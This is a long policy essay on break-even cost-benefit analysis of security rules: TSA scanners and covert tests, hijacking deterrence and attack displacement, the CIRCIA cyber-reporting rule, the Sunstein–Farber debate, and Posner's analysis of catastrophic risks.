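The company gathers experts twice a year to review intelligence, past attacks and even how often Arabic media mention particular cities, and to estimate how likely the various kinds of attack are. LaTourrette and Willis explain that analysts turn to experts because terrorist attacks are rare and have complicated, changing social causes, so analysts can't rely on physics as they do when forecasting floods. The National Research Council drew a similar contrast when it reviewed DHS's methods. Mueller and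 Stewart quote its praise for the department's models of natural hazards, which rest on extensive data and which researchers have checked against events. The council found no method for terrorism adequate to support decisions.

The company offers three sets of probabilities, for a reduced, standard and increased threat. This presents the disagreement honestly, but an insurer or regulator still has to choose among them with no record of successful predictions as a guide.

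Some past estimates of the threat were badly wrong. Mueller (2010), in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, cites an estimate that up to 5,000 al Qaeda operatives were in the United States. By 2005, the FBI and other agencies had concluded in a secret report that they could not find a single true al Qaeda sleeper cell. Mueller adds that the United States had legally admitted well over a billion foreigners since the September 11 attacks, so even if border controls kept out 90% of al Qaeda's operatives, some should have entered and the police should have caught a few.

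Mueller and Stewart suggest that such errors came partly from the Threat Matrix, a daily spreadsheet of thousands of possible threats that gave senior officials little they could act on. George Tenet, then the CIA director, later wrote that believing even half of it could drive a person crazy. People who read such a list every morning will probably overestimate the danger. But experts can also underestimate it, since the September 2001 attacks took the same agencies by surprise. An analyst cannot tell from a few famous mistakes how much to adjust an expert's estimate, or in which direction.

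Waiting to see which expert is right would not help much either. If one expert puts the chance of a large attack at 1% a year and another at 5%, then after 25 years without one the evidence favours the first by less than three to one. Estimates of common events are much easier to check. CSIS's *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States* counts 27 jihadist attacks and 46 disrupted plots between 2013 and 2019, or about ten a year, so an expert who had predicted a hundred a year would have known within months that the estimate was too high. An analyst could reasonably give more weight to experts who do well on such questions, but an expert who predicts the number of shootings and pipe bombs well may still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about a nuclear attack.

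## How much does a measure reduce the risk once attackers respond to it?

Analysts are often nearly as unsure about how much a measure reduces risk as they are about the attack rate. They can estimate a checkpoint's detection rate by sending people through with fake bombs and counting how many the officers catch, but this test doesn't measure how attackers respond to the checkpoint. Some would-be bombers may give up when they hear about the scanners, while others may bomb a train instead or design a device that the scanners can't detect. A scanner could therefore reduce the risk by deterring attackers even if it never finds a bomb, and could achieve very little despite finding every bomb if the bombers all move to railway stations.

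### What undercover testers found

In 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office tried to carry weapons and mock explosives through airport checkpoints. The Washington Times (2015) reported that officers failed to stop them in 67 of 70 tests, a detection rate of 4%. With only 70 tests, the true rate could have been as high as about 12%, which would still be very poor.

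The figure comes from a leak, because TSA classifies the results. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee as inspector general, said that his auditors had no special training and got consistent results at eight airports of different sizes. The failures involved technology, procedures and human error. Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, says the auditors tested both the officers and the software that reads the body scanners' images, so the results bear directly on the scanners.

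The office tested checkpoints again two years later and reported vulnerabilities in both the officers' performance and the equipment in *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), but it did not publish a failure rate. A source told ABC News that 80% was "in the ballpark", according to AviationPros' *TSA Fails Most Tests in Latest Undercover Operation at U.S. Airports* (2017). CBS News put the rate at over 70%, according to Washington Free Beacon's *DHS Investigation*. No leaked rate is available for the most recent round, which ended with a report in November 2025. DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*.

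The next table shows the scanners' break-even point at the leaked rates, assuming that scanners do nothing except find bombs. The costs and losses come from the comparison of TSA's estimates with Stewart and Mueller's.

| Share of otherwise successful attacks that scanners stop | Break-even at TSA's cost and the loss of a Boeing 737-800: one attack every… | Break-even at Stewart and Mueller's cost and average loss: one attack every… |
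|---|---|---|
| 87.5% (Stewart and Mueller's 2011 model) | 6 years | 19 years |
| 30% (2017 tests, CBS figure) | 2 years | 6.5 years |
| 20% (2017 tests, ABC figure) | 16 months | 4 years |
| 4% (2015 tests) | 3.5 months | 11 months |

Based on the 2015 result, the scanners would be worth their cost only if bombers would otherwise destroy at least one airliner a year, even with the larger of the two losses.

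Tests only approximate real attacks. An auditor isn't afraid of prison or death, so he may look calmer than a real bomber, but a terrorist group might train its bombers to hide a device better than an untrained auditor can. Metal detectors might also have caught some of the items the officers found, in which case the scanners' own contribution was less than 4%.

Roth also told the committee that TSA's screening of checked bags had not improved between 2009 and 2014, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it. If spending leaves the detection rate unchanged, it can pay for itself only by deterring attackers.

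### When hijackings were common enough to count

Attackers once struck American airliners so often that economists could directly study how they responded to security measures. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes 1977) applied the economic theory of crime to hijackers, treating them as people who weigh what they hope to gain against the chance and severity of punishment.

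The first recorded hijacking of an American airliner took place in May 1961, and Landes counts only seven more up to 1967. Hijackings then rose to more than 20 a year, peaking at 38 in 1969, according to *Can crime be deterred* (Rose 2016), a blog post about Landes's study. The authorities caught only about 15% of the hijackers between 1968 and 1972. In 1973 the government began requiring screening of all passengers and their carry-on bags, and hijackings fell to one or two a year.

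Landes estimated that screening added $194 million to security costs from 1973 to 1976, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred. Dividing the total by those figures gives 21 to 60 hijackings deterred. Comparing the years before and after 1973 would give more than 70, but that number could include the effects of other changes. Rose mentions that Americans had begun to hear how badly Cuba treated hijackers, and in February 1973 Cuba agreed to put them on trial or send them back.

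Landes also calculated that screening would break even if being hijacked cost each passenger between $76,718 and $219,221. That is roughly $460,000 to $1.3 million today, since consumer prices have risen about sixfold. At the Department of Transportation's current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, the chance of a hijacked passenger dying would have to be 3% to 9% for screening to break even on deaths alone. Most hijackings of that period ended without deaths, so Landes had good reason to call the costs of screening enormous, and his cost figure left out the time that passengers lost.

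The benefit in this calculation is the hijackings that were never attempted. A covert test at a checkpoint in 1973 would have measured how many guns the officers found, but not the fall in attempts.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

Landes counted only hijackings, but Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at whether terrorists switched to other kinds of attack. They took quarterly counts of each type of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988, predicted each count from the past values of all of them, and tested whether the counts shifted when governments adopted each of six policies. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose.

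University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that metal detectors reduced the number of hijackings but left the total number of terrorist incidents the same, so other attacks replaced hijackings one for one. If each replacement did as much harm as the hijacking it replaced, screening averted no loss from terrorism, and no attack rate would have justified it on those grounds. Kidnappings might have increased in the 1970s for other reasons, which statistical methods can only partly rule out. But the result fits START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, which also found that metal detectors reduced hijackings without reducing other kinds of attack.

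These findings and Landes's can both be true because the two studies counted different people. Many American hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, which they could not get by assassinating a diplomat. A terrorist group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can get either from a kidnapping. Even ordinary criminals sometimes switched methods, though. Rose describes 18 hijackers who demanded ransoms and then parachuted out of the plane, a method that took over as Cuba lost its appeal but worked for only one of them.

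An analyst can include displacement, the shift of attacks to other targets, in the break-even calculation. Suppose a measure deters 80% of the attackers who would otherwise have succeeded against one target, and half of those deterred strike somewhere else and cause the same loss. Of every ten attackers, two still succeed at the original target, four succeed elsewhere and four give up. The risk to the target's owner falls by 80%, but the total risk falls by only 40%. If the measure costs $100 million a year and each attack would do $2 billion of harm, counting displacement doubles the attack rate at which the measure breaks even, from one attack every 16 years to one every eight.

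The loss at the second target matters as much as the number of attackers who move. The general formula is

net risk reduction = share deterred × (1 − share of those who move × relative loss)

where the relative loss is the expected loss from an attack on the second target divided by the loss at the first. The table uses the same cost and loss as before.

| Deterred attackers who strike elsewhere | Relative loss | Net risk reduction | Break-even: one attack every… |
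|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 16 years |
| Half | 0.25 | 70% | 14 years |
| Half | 1 | 40% | 8 years |
| All | 0.5 | 40% | 8 years |
| Half | 2 | 0% | Never breaks even |

The case of the Tel Aviv bomber who turned away from a guarded mall shows how hard it is to judge the relative loss. Israeli officials believe such changes of plan reduced the number of deaths. Mueller doubts it, because people are often packed more closely on the pavement outside a mall than inside it.

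Mueller thinks most protection is pointless because attackers can switch to other targets. The government had a list of about 200 important bridges to protect, but a terrorist set on destroying a bridge can choose the 201st, or one of the country's 590,000 highway overpasses. He recommends comparing every protective measure with leaving the target unprotected and saving the money to rebuild and compensate the victims. He thinks protection makes more sense when it can cover a whole class of targets. Robbers lost interest in city buses once passengers had to pay the exact fare into a locked box, because no bus carried cash they could reach.

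He also argues that terrorists often choose targets almost at random. One man planned to bomb a mall in Rockford, Illinois, because it was nearby, using grenades that turned out to be fakes supplied by an FBI informant. This casts some doubt on the claim that terrorists easily move on to another target. Someone who picks the nearest mall without studying its security isn't looking for the least protected one, so guards may stop him rather than divert him. If most attackers are like him, displacement should be well below 100%.

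Airliners are probably the targets most worth protecting even if displacement is high, because people can stop flying if a bombing frightens them. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from the London bombings of 2005 at $5 billion, a fifth of the $25 billion they use for a downed airliner. If every deterred bomber instead carried out an attack like London's, a measure that deterred 80% of airliner bombers would still reduce risk by a net 64%.

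Displacement applies only to attackers who remain free. If the police arrest a man on his way to the airport, he can't go and bomb a bridge, so measures that catch attackers deserve more credit than measures that only deter them. This is a good argument for police and intelligence work. Mueller and Stewart make a similar one, saying they would rather spend extra money on the FBI than on scanners and air marshals because the FBI deals with every kind of terrorism.

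### Attackers who never try

Covert tests can't measure deterrence because the testers are assigned to attempt an attack. Stewart and Mueller's 2011 model also assumes that scanners push bombers towards less reliable detonators and smaller bombs. If the chance of detection falls from 50% to 4% and these two effects stay at 50% each, scanners still stop 76% of otherwise successful attacks. On Stewart and Mueller's cost and loss, they would then break even at one such attack every 16 years, compared with one every 11 months if detection were their only effect. Nobody has measured the other two effects, so the case for the scanners could depend almost entirely on two untested percentages.

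Mueller and Stewart accept that security affects what terrorists do. For instance, terrorists who wanted to attack the American military have usually chosen urban recruiting offices over well-guarded bases. But Mueller and Stewart doubt that deterrence prevents much harm. They argue that a dedicated terrorist can always find another target, so anyone whom security deters altogether must have lacked commitment and would probably have achieved little. They also point out that there were very few plots in the months and years after September 2001, before the new measures were working properly.

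The argument about commitment is weaker than it looks, because attackers who give up easily can still do a lot of harm if nothing stops them. A metal detector and a bag search were enough to stop most hijackers of the early 1970s, yet without those checks they had been seizing more than 20 planes a year. The calculation depends on the harm people would have done without the measure.

The argument from timing is better, but it depends on how often terrorists would have attacked. If they had been ready to carry out hundreds of bombings a year, at least a few dozen would have happened before the new measures took effect. If they would have carried out one very large attack every five years on average, there was an 82% chance of seeing none in the first year even without the measures.

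The leak of the 2015 results is another rough test of deterrence. From that June, anyone could read that checkpoints missed 96% of weapons and mock explosives. If fear of the checkpoints had been holding back a significant number of bombers, some of them should then have made an attempt, but there has been no sign of a surge. Perhaps would-be bombers didn't believe the reports, or feared the FBI more than the scanners. The simplest explanation is that there were very few of them to deter, which would mean that the checkpoints did little to keep attacks rare before the leak.

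### Attackers who learn

Terrorists may also change their weapons, as the plots with shoes, liquids and underwear showed. In March 2017, TSA added screening measures after intelligence agencies confirmed that terrorist organizations could hide explosives in laptops, according to *Aviation Security*, the Government Accountability Office's review of TSA's covert tests.

Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that attackers may adapt in this way and that measures may become less effective over time, but they argue that most terrorists aren't very good at adapting. They cite Michael Kenney, who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and studied court documents in Britain and Spain. He found that Islamist militants there planned poorly, made frequent mistakes and had a limited ability to learn. His findings probably describe the typical plotter well, but the most skilled groups could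 account for most of the expected loss.

DHS may not have an adequate model of how attackers respond to security measures. The National Research Council's 2010 review found none of the department's methods for analyzing terrorism risk adequate to support decisions, and added that DHS had paid "little effective attention" to the fundamental features of the problem.

Without a reliable model of how attackers will respond, an analyst can still calculate the break-even point twice, once for attackers who carry on as before and once for attackers who find the gap. The shoe rule that DHS dropped in 2025 is a good candidate for this approach. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on' policy* (2026) reports that the inspector general's latest audit found that TSA's scanners can't effectively screen shoes, and that Senator Tammy Duckworth asked TSA in April 2026 to bring the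 rule back.

On the earlier figures, the rule had to stop about 3.2% of all attempted bombings to break even. Suppose that a tenth of bombers would succeed if the scanners couldn't see their bombs, roughly as in the 2011 model without scanners. Of the four plots by passengers against American airliners since September 2001, one involved shoes. If a quarter of future bombers used shoes, the rule could stop at most 2.5% of all attempts, too few to break even. If every bomber learned that the scanners miss bombs in shoes and hid them there, the rule would only have to stop about a third of those who would otherwise succeed.

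Bombers don't seem to exploit every weakness they could find. Mueller observed in 2010 that passengers flying to the United States from many foreign airports, including Heathrow, could keep their shoes on, and that nobody had used this to try another shoe bomb. The gap had been open for years, and anyone who had taken such a flight could have noticed it. The audit may, however, have made the gap at American airports better known.

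## Does the method discipline regulators or let them justify anything?

Most official break-even analyses of security measures appear in regulatory impact analyses, the studies of costs and benefits that US agencies must publish when they issue major rules. Because the method lets an agency skip the hardest estimate, an agency that already wants a rule could calculate how many attacks the rule must avert, note that this many attacks are possible, and issue it. Supporters reply that a threshold still gives critics more to dispute than an unquantified claim that the rule will make people safer.

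### What the White House requires

Agencies write cost-benefit analyses under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. They have to assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives, including doing nothing, and choose the one with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires something else. The benefits include those that are "difficult to quantify but are nevertheless essential to consider". OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the analysis. Dudley, a former head of OIRA, explains in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) that the analysis informs the decision but doesn't settle it, because officials also have to consider the law, politics and who bears the costs.

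The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which OMB issued in 2003. In 2023 OMB replaced it with a version that applied break-even analysis to catastrophic events. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, that version took effect for proposed rules in March 2024. OMB has since reinstated the 2003 text, as an executive order of 31 January 2025 directed (White House, 2025), and it is in force in late 2026.

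In its 2003 circular, OMB recommends threshold analysis, its name for break-even analysis, and asks the agency to say which unquantified effects are most important and why. But OMB does not require the agency to show that the benefits reach the threshold. Farber (2014) notes in *Breaking Bad?* that OMB presents the result as one aid among several and never explicitly tells agencies to treat it as decisive. An agency can comply by publishing a threshold without saying whether the rule meets it.

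### What a published threshold can hide

Scott Farrow and Stuart Shapiro examined how DHS uses the method in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*. They found that security rules had mostly not undergone the cost-benefit analysis that is routine for transport, environmental and safety rules, partly because the probabilities and consequences of attacks are poorly understood. They also identified key assumptions that DHS makes implicitly in its break-even calculations. They recommend that DHS move towards a more explicit comparison of benefits and costs, though they acknowledge that this would be difficult.

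Unstated assumptions can greatly change a break-even result. Suppose an agency reports that a rule costing $100 million a year breaks even if it averts one $2 billion attack every 20 years. If the rule stops only half of all attacks, one must be attempted every ten years for the rule to break even. If half of the attackers it stops then strike somewhere else and do as much harm, the interval falls to five years. If the typical attack also does only $1 billion of harm, it falls to two and a half years. The break-even attack rate is then eight times the one the agency reported, even though its division was correct.

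Hidden assumptions can also work against a rule. TSA's body scanners looked less worthwhile because the agency counted only the direct losses from an attack. Readers therefore cannot correct for unstated assumptions by treating every result an agency publishes as too favorable to the rule.

LaTourrette and Willis's study of the land-border rule came closer to what Farrow and Shapiro recommend. Its numbers were very uncertain, but a critic could see which ones to dispute.

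### A rule on reporting cyberattacks

A rule that DHS is about to finish offers a more recent test. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, to make companies in critical industries report serious cyberattacks. CISA's proposed rule, issued in April 2024, would give companies 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, from energy to healthcare, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

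The CIRCIA rule is not yet in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline after many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. CISA sent the final rule to OIRA on 1 October 2026, and OIRA was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

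An incident report does little for the company that files it, since the attack has already happened. CISA would use the reports to recognize when seemingly separate incidents belong to one campaign and to warn other likely targets. The benefit is therefore mostly the incidents that other organizations avoid, and avoided incidents cannot be counted.

When CISA proposed the rule, it estimated a cost of about $2.6 billion over 11 years, including $1.4 billion for industry, and expected about 210,000 reports. To break even, the average report would have to avert about $12,000 of harm. The table uses CISA's totals to show how often a report would have to avert an incident. Discounting, which the table ignores, would make the rule slightly harder to justify because companies pay some of the costs before anyone files a report.

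| Loss from one averted incident | Averted incidents needed in 11 years | Reports per averted incident |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 26,000 | 8 |
| $1 million | 2,600 | 80 |
| $10 million | 260 | 800 |
| $1 billion | 2.6 | 80,000 |

The rule looks very hard to justify if it mainly averts small incidents, because one report in eight would have to prevent an incident. If each incident costs $10 million, the threshold is one report in 800, which is much more plausible. A single report about a new method of attack could lead to a warning that protects dozens of companies. But many reports will describe attacks that CISA already knows about, and some will arrive after the attackers have hit all their targets.

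The break-even point also depends on how many reports the government would receive without the rule. Companies can already report incidents voluntarily, and CISA introduced a better form for this in November 2026. Some also report to other federal agencies. If a fifth of the 210,000 reports would have reached the government anyway, the whole cost is spread over the other 168,000, which raises the break-even point to about $15,500 per report. CISA can't use a good warning that came from a voluntary report as evidence that the rule passes, because that warning would have happened without the rule.

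### Sunstein's case for the method

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, is probably the best-known supporter of break-even analysis in regulation. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) argues that agencies should quantify what they can and then calculate how large the remaining benefits would have to be to justify a rule's cost. He thinks agencies can limit the method's misuse by setting upper or lower bounds on those benefits, or by comparing them with something that already has a value, such as a statistical life. If they can do neither, they should at least identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost.

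His main example is a 2014 rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, and the benefits it could put a dollar value on to be worth $265 million to $396 million. For the rule to break even, the other benefits would have to be worth $150 million to $355 million. The department went ahead with the rule, pointing out that many of the victims are very young children, that a parent is sometimes the driver, that disabled and old people are also at risk, and that cameras make parking easier.

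That list of reasons does not show that the benefits reach the threshold, but break-even analysis lets us check. If all the quantified benefits came from preventing deaths, the rule would break even at about $12 million to $21 million per death prevented, or 1.4 to 2.3 times the usual $9 million. That may well seem reasonable to someone who thinks about a parent reversing over their own child. Easier parking might be enough on its own. Americans buy roughly 16 million new vehicles a year, so a gap of $200 million comes to about $13 per vehicle, which plenty of drivers would pay for a better view behind them.

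The same approach gives a useful result for the cyber rule, which costs about $750 a year for each of the 316,000 organizations it covers. Ignoring any benefit to everyone else, the rule would break even if the extra warnings were worth that much to the average covered organization. CISA could compare this figure with what companies already pay private firms for information about cyber threats. An IT manager could have a sensible opinion about whether better warnings are worth $750 a year, whereas no one can have one about the annual probability of a nuclear attack.

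Sunstein's last resort, stating the conditions under which a rule would be worth its cost, constrains an agency much less. CISA could truthfully say that its rule is worthwhile if one report in 800 averts a $10 million incident, but it could just as truthfully say that a rule costing a hundred times as much is worthwhile if one report in eight does. Some condition would justify any rule whose maximum possible benefit exceeds its cost. Sunstein accepts that in rare cases regulators will simply have to choose.

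He also points out that quantification comes in degrees, since even a confident estimate is a probability spread over a range. This helps his argument because it means break-even analysis doesn't need a separate category of "unquantifiable" benefits. An agency can use it whenever its estimates are poor enough that readers should know how wrong they could be without changing the decision.

### Farber's objections

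In an article replying to Sunstein, Berkeley law professor Daniel Farber accepts that break-even analysis may be useful in some cases. But he thinks Sunstein goes beyond OMB by treating it as the controlling test in nearly all cases where analysts can't fully quantify costs and benefits.

Farber's most important objection concerns the upper and lower bounds. Agencies use the method when they are too uncertain to estimate a quantity, and he doubts that they can then reliably say how high or low it might be. Suppose CISA's experts think that between one report in 100 and one in 10,000 will avert a $10 million incident, which makes the average report worth between $1,000 and $100,000. The break-even point of $12,000 is well inside that range, so CISA can't use the calculation to decide. It would have helped only if the experts had been more confident, or if the rule had been far cheaper or more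 expensive.

This seems right about the hard cases, but some security measures are easier to judge. Hardened cockpit doors cost so little, and air marshals so much, that even a very loose bound on the rate of hijackings is enough to show that the doors pass a break-even test and the marshals fail it. Farber himself says that the method should be more reliable when an agency has good information about the limits of a risk.

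Farber also worries about tail risks, where the likely harm is well below the break-even point but there is a small chance that it is far above. An official who asks only whether the benefits will *probably* exceed the costs will then make the wrong decision. The cyber rule may pose this problem. Suppose that one report in 40,000 averts a disaster costing $1 billion and the others achieve nothing. Although a typical report is worthless, the average value is $25,000, twice what the rule needs. Using the average solves the problem if the analyst includes the rare disasters, but Farber argues that she may not think of them. He cites officials who failed to anticipate terrorists flying airliners into buildings and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown.

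Farber blames some of these failures on psychology. People in close-knit groups suppress doubts, notice evidence that suits them, treat small risks as zero and give too little weight to losses in the distant future. After several years without a disaster, officials may become more confident that the risk is negligible. OIRA's staff have the same weaknesses, and because much of their work is restraining other agencies, he expects them to underestimate risks that are hard to measure.

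In counterterrorism, officials have often overestimated the threat, as when they expected a wave of attacks after September 2001. They seem to underestimate disasters they haven't thought of and overestimate the risk of another like the one they have just seen. Break-even analysis corrects neither mistake, but it does show that such mistakes matter, because an official who says the threshold is easy to meet must be assuming some attack rate.

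Farber also questions the benchmarks used for values such as dignity. In its analysis of a rule on rape in prisons, the government valued preventing the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000, and some kinds of unwanted sexual touching by staff at $600. Farber calculates that the first figures imply that a person would accept a yearly one-in-a-hundred chance of rape for about $4,000 in extra pay, and he sees no reason to believe that. If another agency borrowed such a figure as a benchmark, its break-even result would look solid but depend on a number that almost nobody would defend. TSA would have the same problem with its body scanner rule if it tried to value lost privacy by comparing it with some other indignity.

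The alternatives Farber considers are formal methods for making decisions under uncertainty, surveys of what people would pay, plain descriptions of what an agency can't quantify, and the use of statutes or political accountability to settle close cases. The last fits the cyber rule well. Congress has already decided that companies must report serious incidents, so a break-even point for having any rule at all would change nothing. CISA can still choose how many companies to cover and how much they have to report. A break-even calculation would be useful for those choices, but CISA's published totals do not provide one.

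Farber presents his objections as possible pitfalls and says that testing them would require a detailed look at how agencies have used the method. He concludes that the case for break-even analysis remains unproven. That is a fair judgment of Sunstein's broader claim, but the calculation takes little extra work once an agency has estimated a rule's cost. The greater risk would be treating the result as settling whether the rule is justified.

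### An excuse not to measure?

Richard Revesz, who later ran OIRA under President Biden, is friendlier to the method but sees it as second best. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), he argues that "unquantifiable" benefits are ones that nobody has quantified yet. Economists once had no figures for the value of a statistical life or the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm done by each ton of carbon dioxide. They now have both, partly because the federal government paid for the research. Revesz welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts money and attention from such research.

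Amy Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, studied the cost-benefit analyses of major rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, the agency left out whole categories of benefits that it had described as important, significant or substantial, because it lacked the data to quantify them. If that is typical, most analyses of major rules omit important benefits. Security agencies are unlikely to do better than the EPA, which can draw on decades of research measuring environmental harm.

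Unquantified benefits do not affect the decision when the measured benefits already exceed the costs. Their break-even point is then zero, and they can only strengthen the case. Sinden's finding matters most for rules such as the one on rear-view cameras, where the measured benefits fall short of the costs. An agency could easily report the break-even point in every such case to show readers how much depends on the missing categories.

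Agencies can also stop quantifying benefits they once quantified. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA said its usual method of valuing the health benefits of cleaner air in dollars had conveyed too much certainty. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency will stop giving those values while it considers other techniques, but will still estimate the emissions its rules prevent.

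Break-even analysis could limit the damage. If a rule costs $50 million a year and prevents 2,000 tons of pollution, it breaks even when preventing a ton is worth $25,000, and anyone can compare that figure with the values the EPA has used before. But those values exist only because the agency and outside researchers did the measuring first. If agencies had relied on break-even analysis from the beginning, there would be nothing to compare the $25,000 with, which strongly supports Revesz's warning.

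His argument applies better to cyberattacks than to terrorism. The reporting rule would produce thousands of records a year on how attackers get in and what damage they do, so CISA could replace much of the guesswork with data within a few years. For bombings of airliners, more research could improve estimates of the loss and of how well scanners work, but there have been too few recent bombings to calculate the attack rate.

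Revesz also thinks break-even analysis can help agencies in court, because judges are often hostile when an agency lets an unquantified benefit override everything else. Sunstein also sees courts demanding a good deal of quantification from financial regulators. Judges have been more lenient with security agencies. The D.C. Circuit upheld the scanner rule even though TSA had never estimated how many attacks would occur without the scanners. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives DHS little reason to do more than the minimum.

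### Stating a best guess

Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, two law professors, want agencies to go further and state their best guess at an uncertain quantity as a probability, even when the evidence is thin. An agency that adopts a rule after calculating a threshold has already acted as if it believed the true value was above that threshold, so it might as well state that belief.

In its scanner rule, TSA gave a break-even threshold of one averted bombing every 5 to 23 years, but not the number of bombings it expected without scanners. Publishing that estimate would have forced an argument that never took place. If TSA had estimated about one bombing every eight years, critics could have compared that with the plots since 2001 and asked why there had not been more failed attempts. If it had estimated about one every 80 years, it would have had to explain why it was buying scanners that could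 not break even.

An agency could guess a number slightly above the threshold, and a determined one probably would, but it would then have to use similar numbers in its other rules. Suppose DHS has ten rules against the same kind of attack, and each breaks even if it averts one attack every ten years. Each threshold seems modest on its own, but together the rules have to avert one attack a year, since the same averted attack can't be counted in full for two rules. If DHS believed that only one attack would otherwise succeed every four years, at most two of the ten rules could break even. Readers could see this if DHS published a single attack rate for all ten rules, but not from ten separate break-even analyses.

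The EPA also complains that a single number looks more certain than it is. CISA could answer this by giving a range, for example that between one report in 200 and one in 2,000 will avert a $10 million incident, with one in 500 as its best guess. At one in 500, the average report would be worth $20,000 and the rule would pass. At one in 2,000, it would be worth $5,000 and the rule would fail. A reader who saw both figures would understand that the rule was a reasonable bet but might waste money.

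### When would the threshold constrain an agency?

A break-even threshold constrains an agency only if some plausible estimate of the unknown would fall short of it. The agency therefore has to publish an estimate alongside the threshold, in the same units and with reasons. If the threshold is a number of averted attacks, the estimate has to allow for attacks the rule would miss and for attackers who would move elsewhere. Otherwise an official can compare a low threshold with a frightening number of plots and conclude that the rule passes.

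The agency should also calculate the threshold for each version of the rule it could adopt. Suppose a narrower cyber rule, of the kind many commenters wanted, would cost $1.6 billion and bring in 170,000 reports (these figures are invented). Each report would have to be worth about $9,400. The full rule would cost another $1 billion and add 40,000 reports, each of which would have to be worth $25,000. An agency that looked only at the full rule's average of about $12,000 per report would miss this difference. The extra reports would come from smaller companies and would probably be less useful than the rest, so an agency that believed the average report was worth $20,000 should choose the narrower rule.

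It is hard to know whether break-even analysis has ever stopped an agency from issuing a bad rule, because agencies publish full analyses of rules they propose or adopt but seldom of ideas they drop early. DHS officials may have abandoned a dozen proposals because the thresholds were absurd, as officials do in an example in the department's dictionary of risk terms, or they may have abandoned none. The published analyses would look much the same either way, so a long list of rules that passed is poor evidence that the test is too easy.

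Agencies could provide better evidence by checking the break-even threshold again after a rule takes effect. Dudley thought OMB should give more guidance on designing rules that agencies can learn from and evaluate later. The cyber rule suits this well, because a company that uses a CISA warning to block an intrusion usually knows it and can tell CISA. After 50,000 reports, CISA should be able to find about 60 averted incidents of $10 million each, or a few hundred smaller ones with the same total. If it found only five, it would have good reason to narrow the rule. TSA can't run the same check on its scanners, because would-be bombers who are deterred don't report it.

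## Can the method be used for a catastrophe that has never happened?

Human extinction has never happened, so it lacks even the thin record that terrorist attacks have left. Break-even analysis looks well suited to such a disaster because the analyst doesn't need to know its probability. The White House's 2023 guidance, since withdrawn, applied the method to catastrophic events. The arithmetic is the same as for a body scanner, but the loss is so large that the usual ways of valuing it start to fail.

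### Inferring a probability from a budget

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, proposed inverse cost-benefit analysis for disasters whose probability is unknown. The method divides what society spends each year to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability that would make the spending reasonable. If scientists think the disaster is far more likely than that, society is probably spending too little. This is break-even analysis with the present budget as the cost and an assumed risk reduction of 100%.

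Posner considered asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and an accident in a particle accelerator. He set aside hostile superintelligent machines, which he thought were decades of research away. The figures in the table come from *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a law professor's long review of Posner's book. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

| Disaster | Spending a year | Loss | Implied probability a year | Estimated probability a year |
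|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-km asteroid | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50–100 million |
| 2-km asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Accelerator accident | $1 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 600 million | See below |
| Bioterrorist attack | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |

Posner reached the $600 trillion figure for human extinction by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling them to allow for people who would never be born, and valuing each life at $50,000. On these numbers, spending on the largest asteroids was about right. But the expected loss from a two-kilometre asteroid, which might kill 1.5 billion people, is $12 billion a year, 3,000 times what society was spending. The bioterrorism estimate is Parson's own guess, and even its low end is 50 times the implied probability.

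Some physicists asked whether collisions in a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could create a particle that would convert all the matter around it, and eventually the whole Earth, into a hyperdense sphere. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year, which over ten years would exceed its costs by $400 million. With his figures and 3% discount rate, the collider would break even if the yearly chance of destroying the Earth were about one in 13 million.

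Two teams of scientists had estimated upper limits on that chance. The limit from CERN, the European laboratory, was one in 500 million a year, while Brookhaven's main figure was one in 500,000. The break-even point lies between them, so the calculation can't show whether the collider is worth running. Later theoretical work strengthened the case that the accident is impossible, which is a much better reason to run the collider than the cost-benefit analysis.

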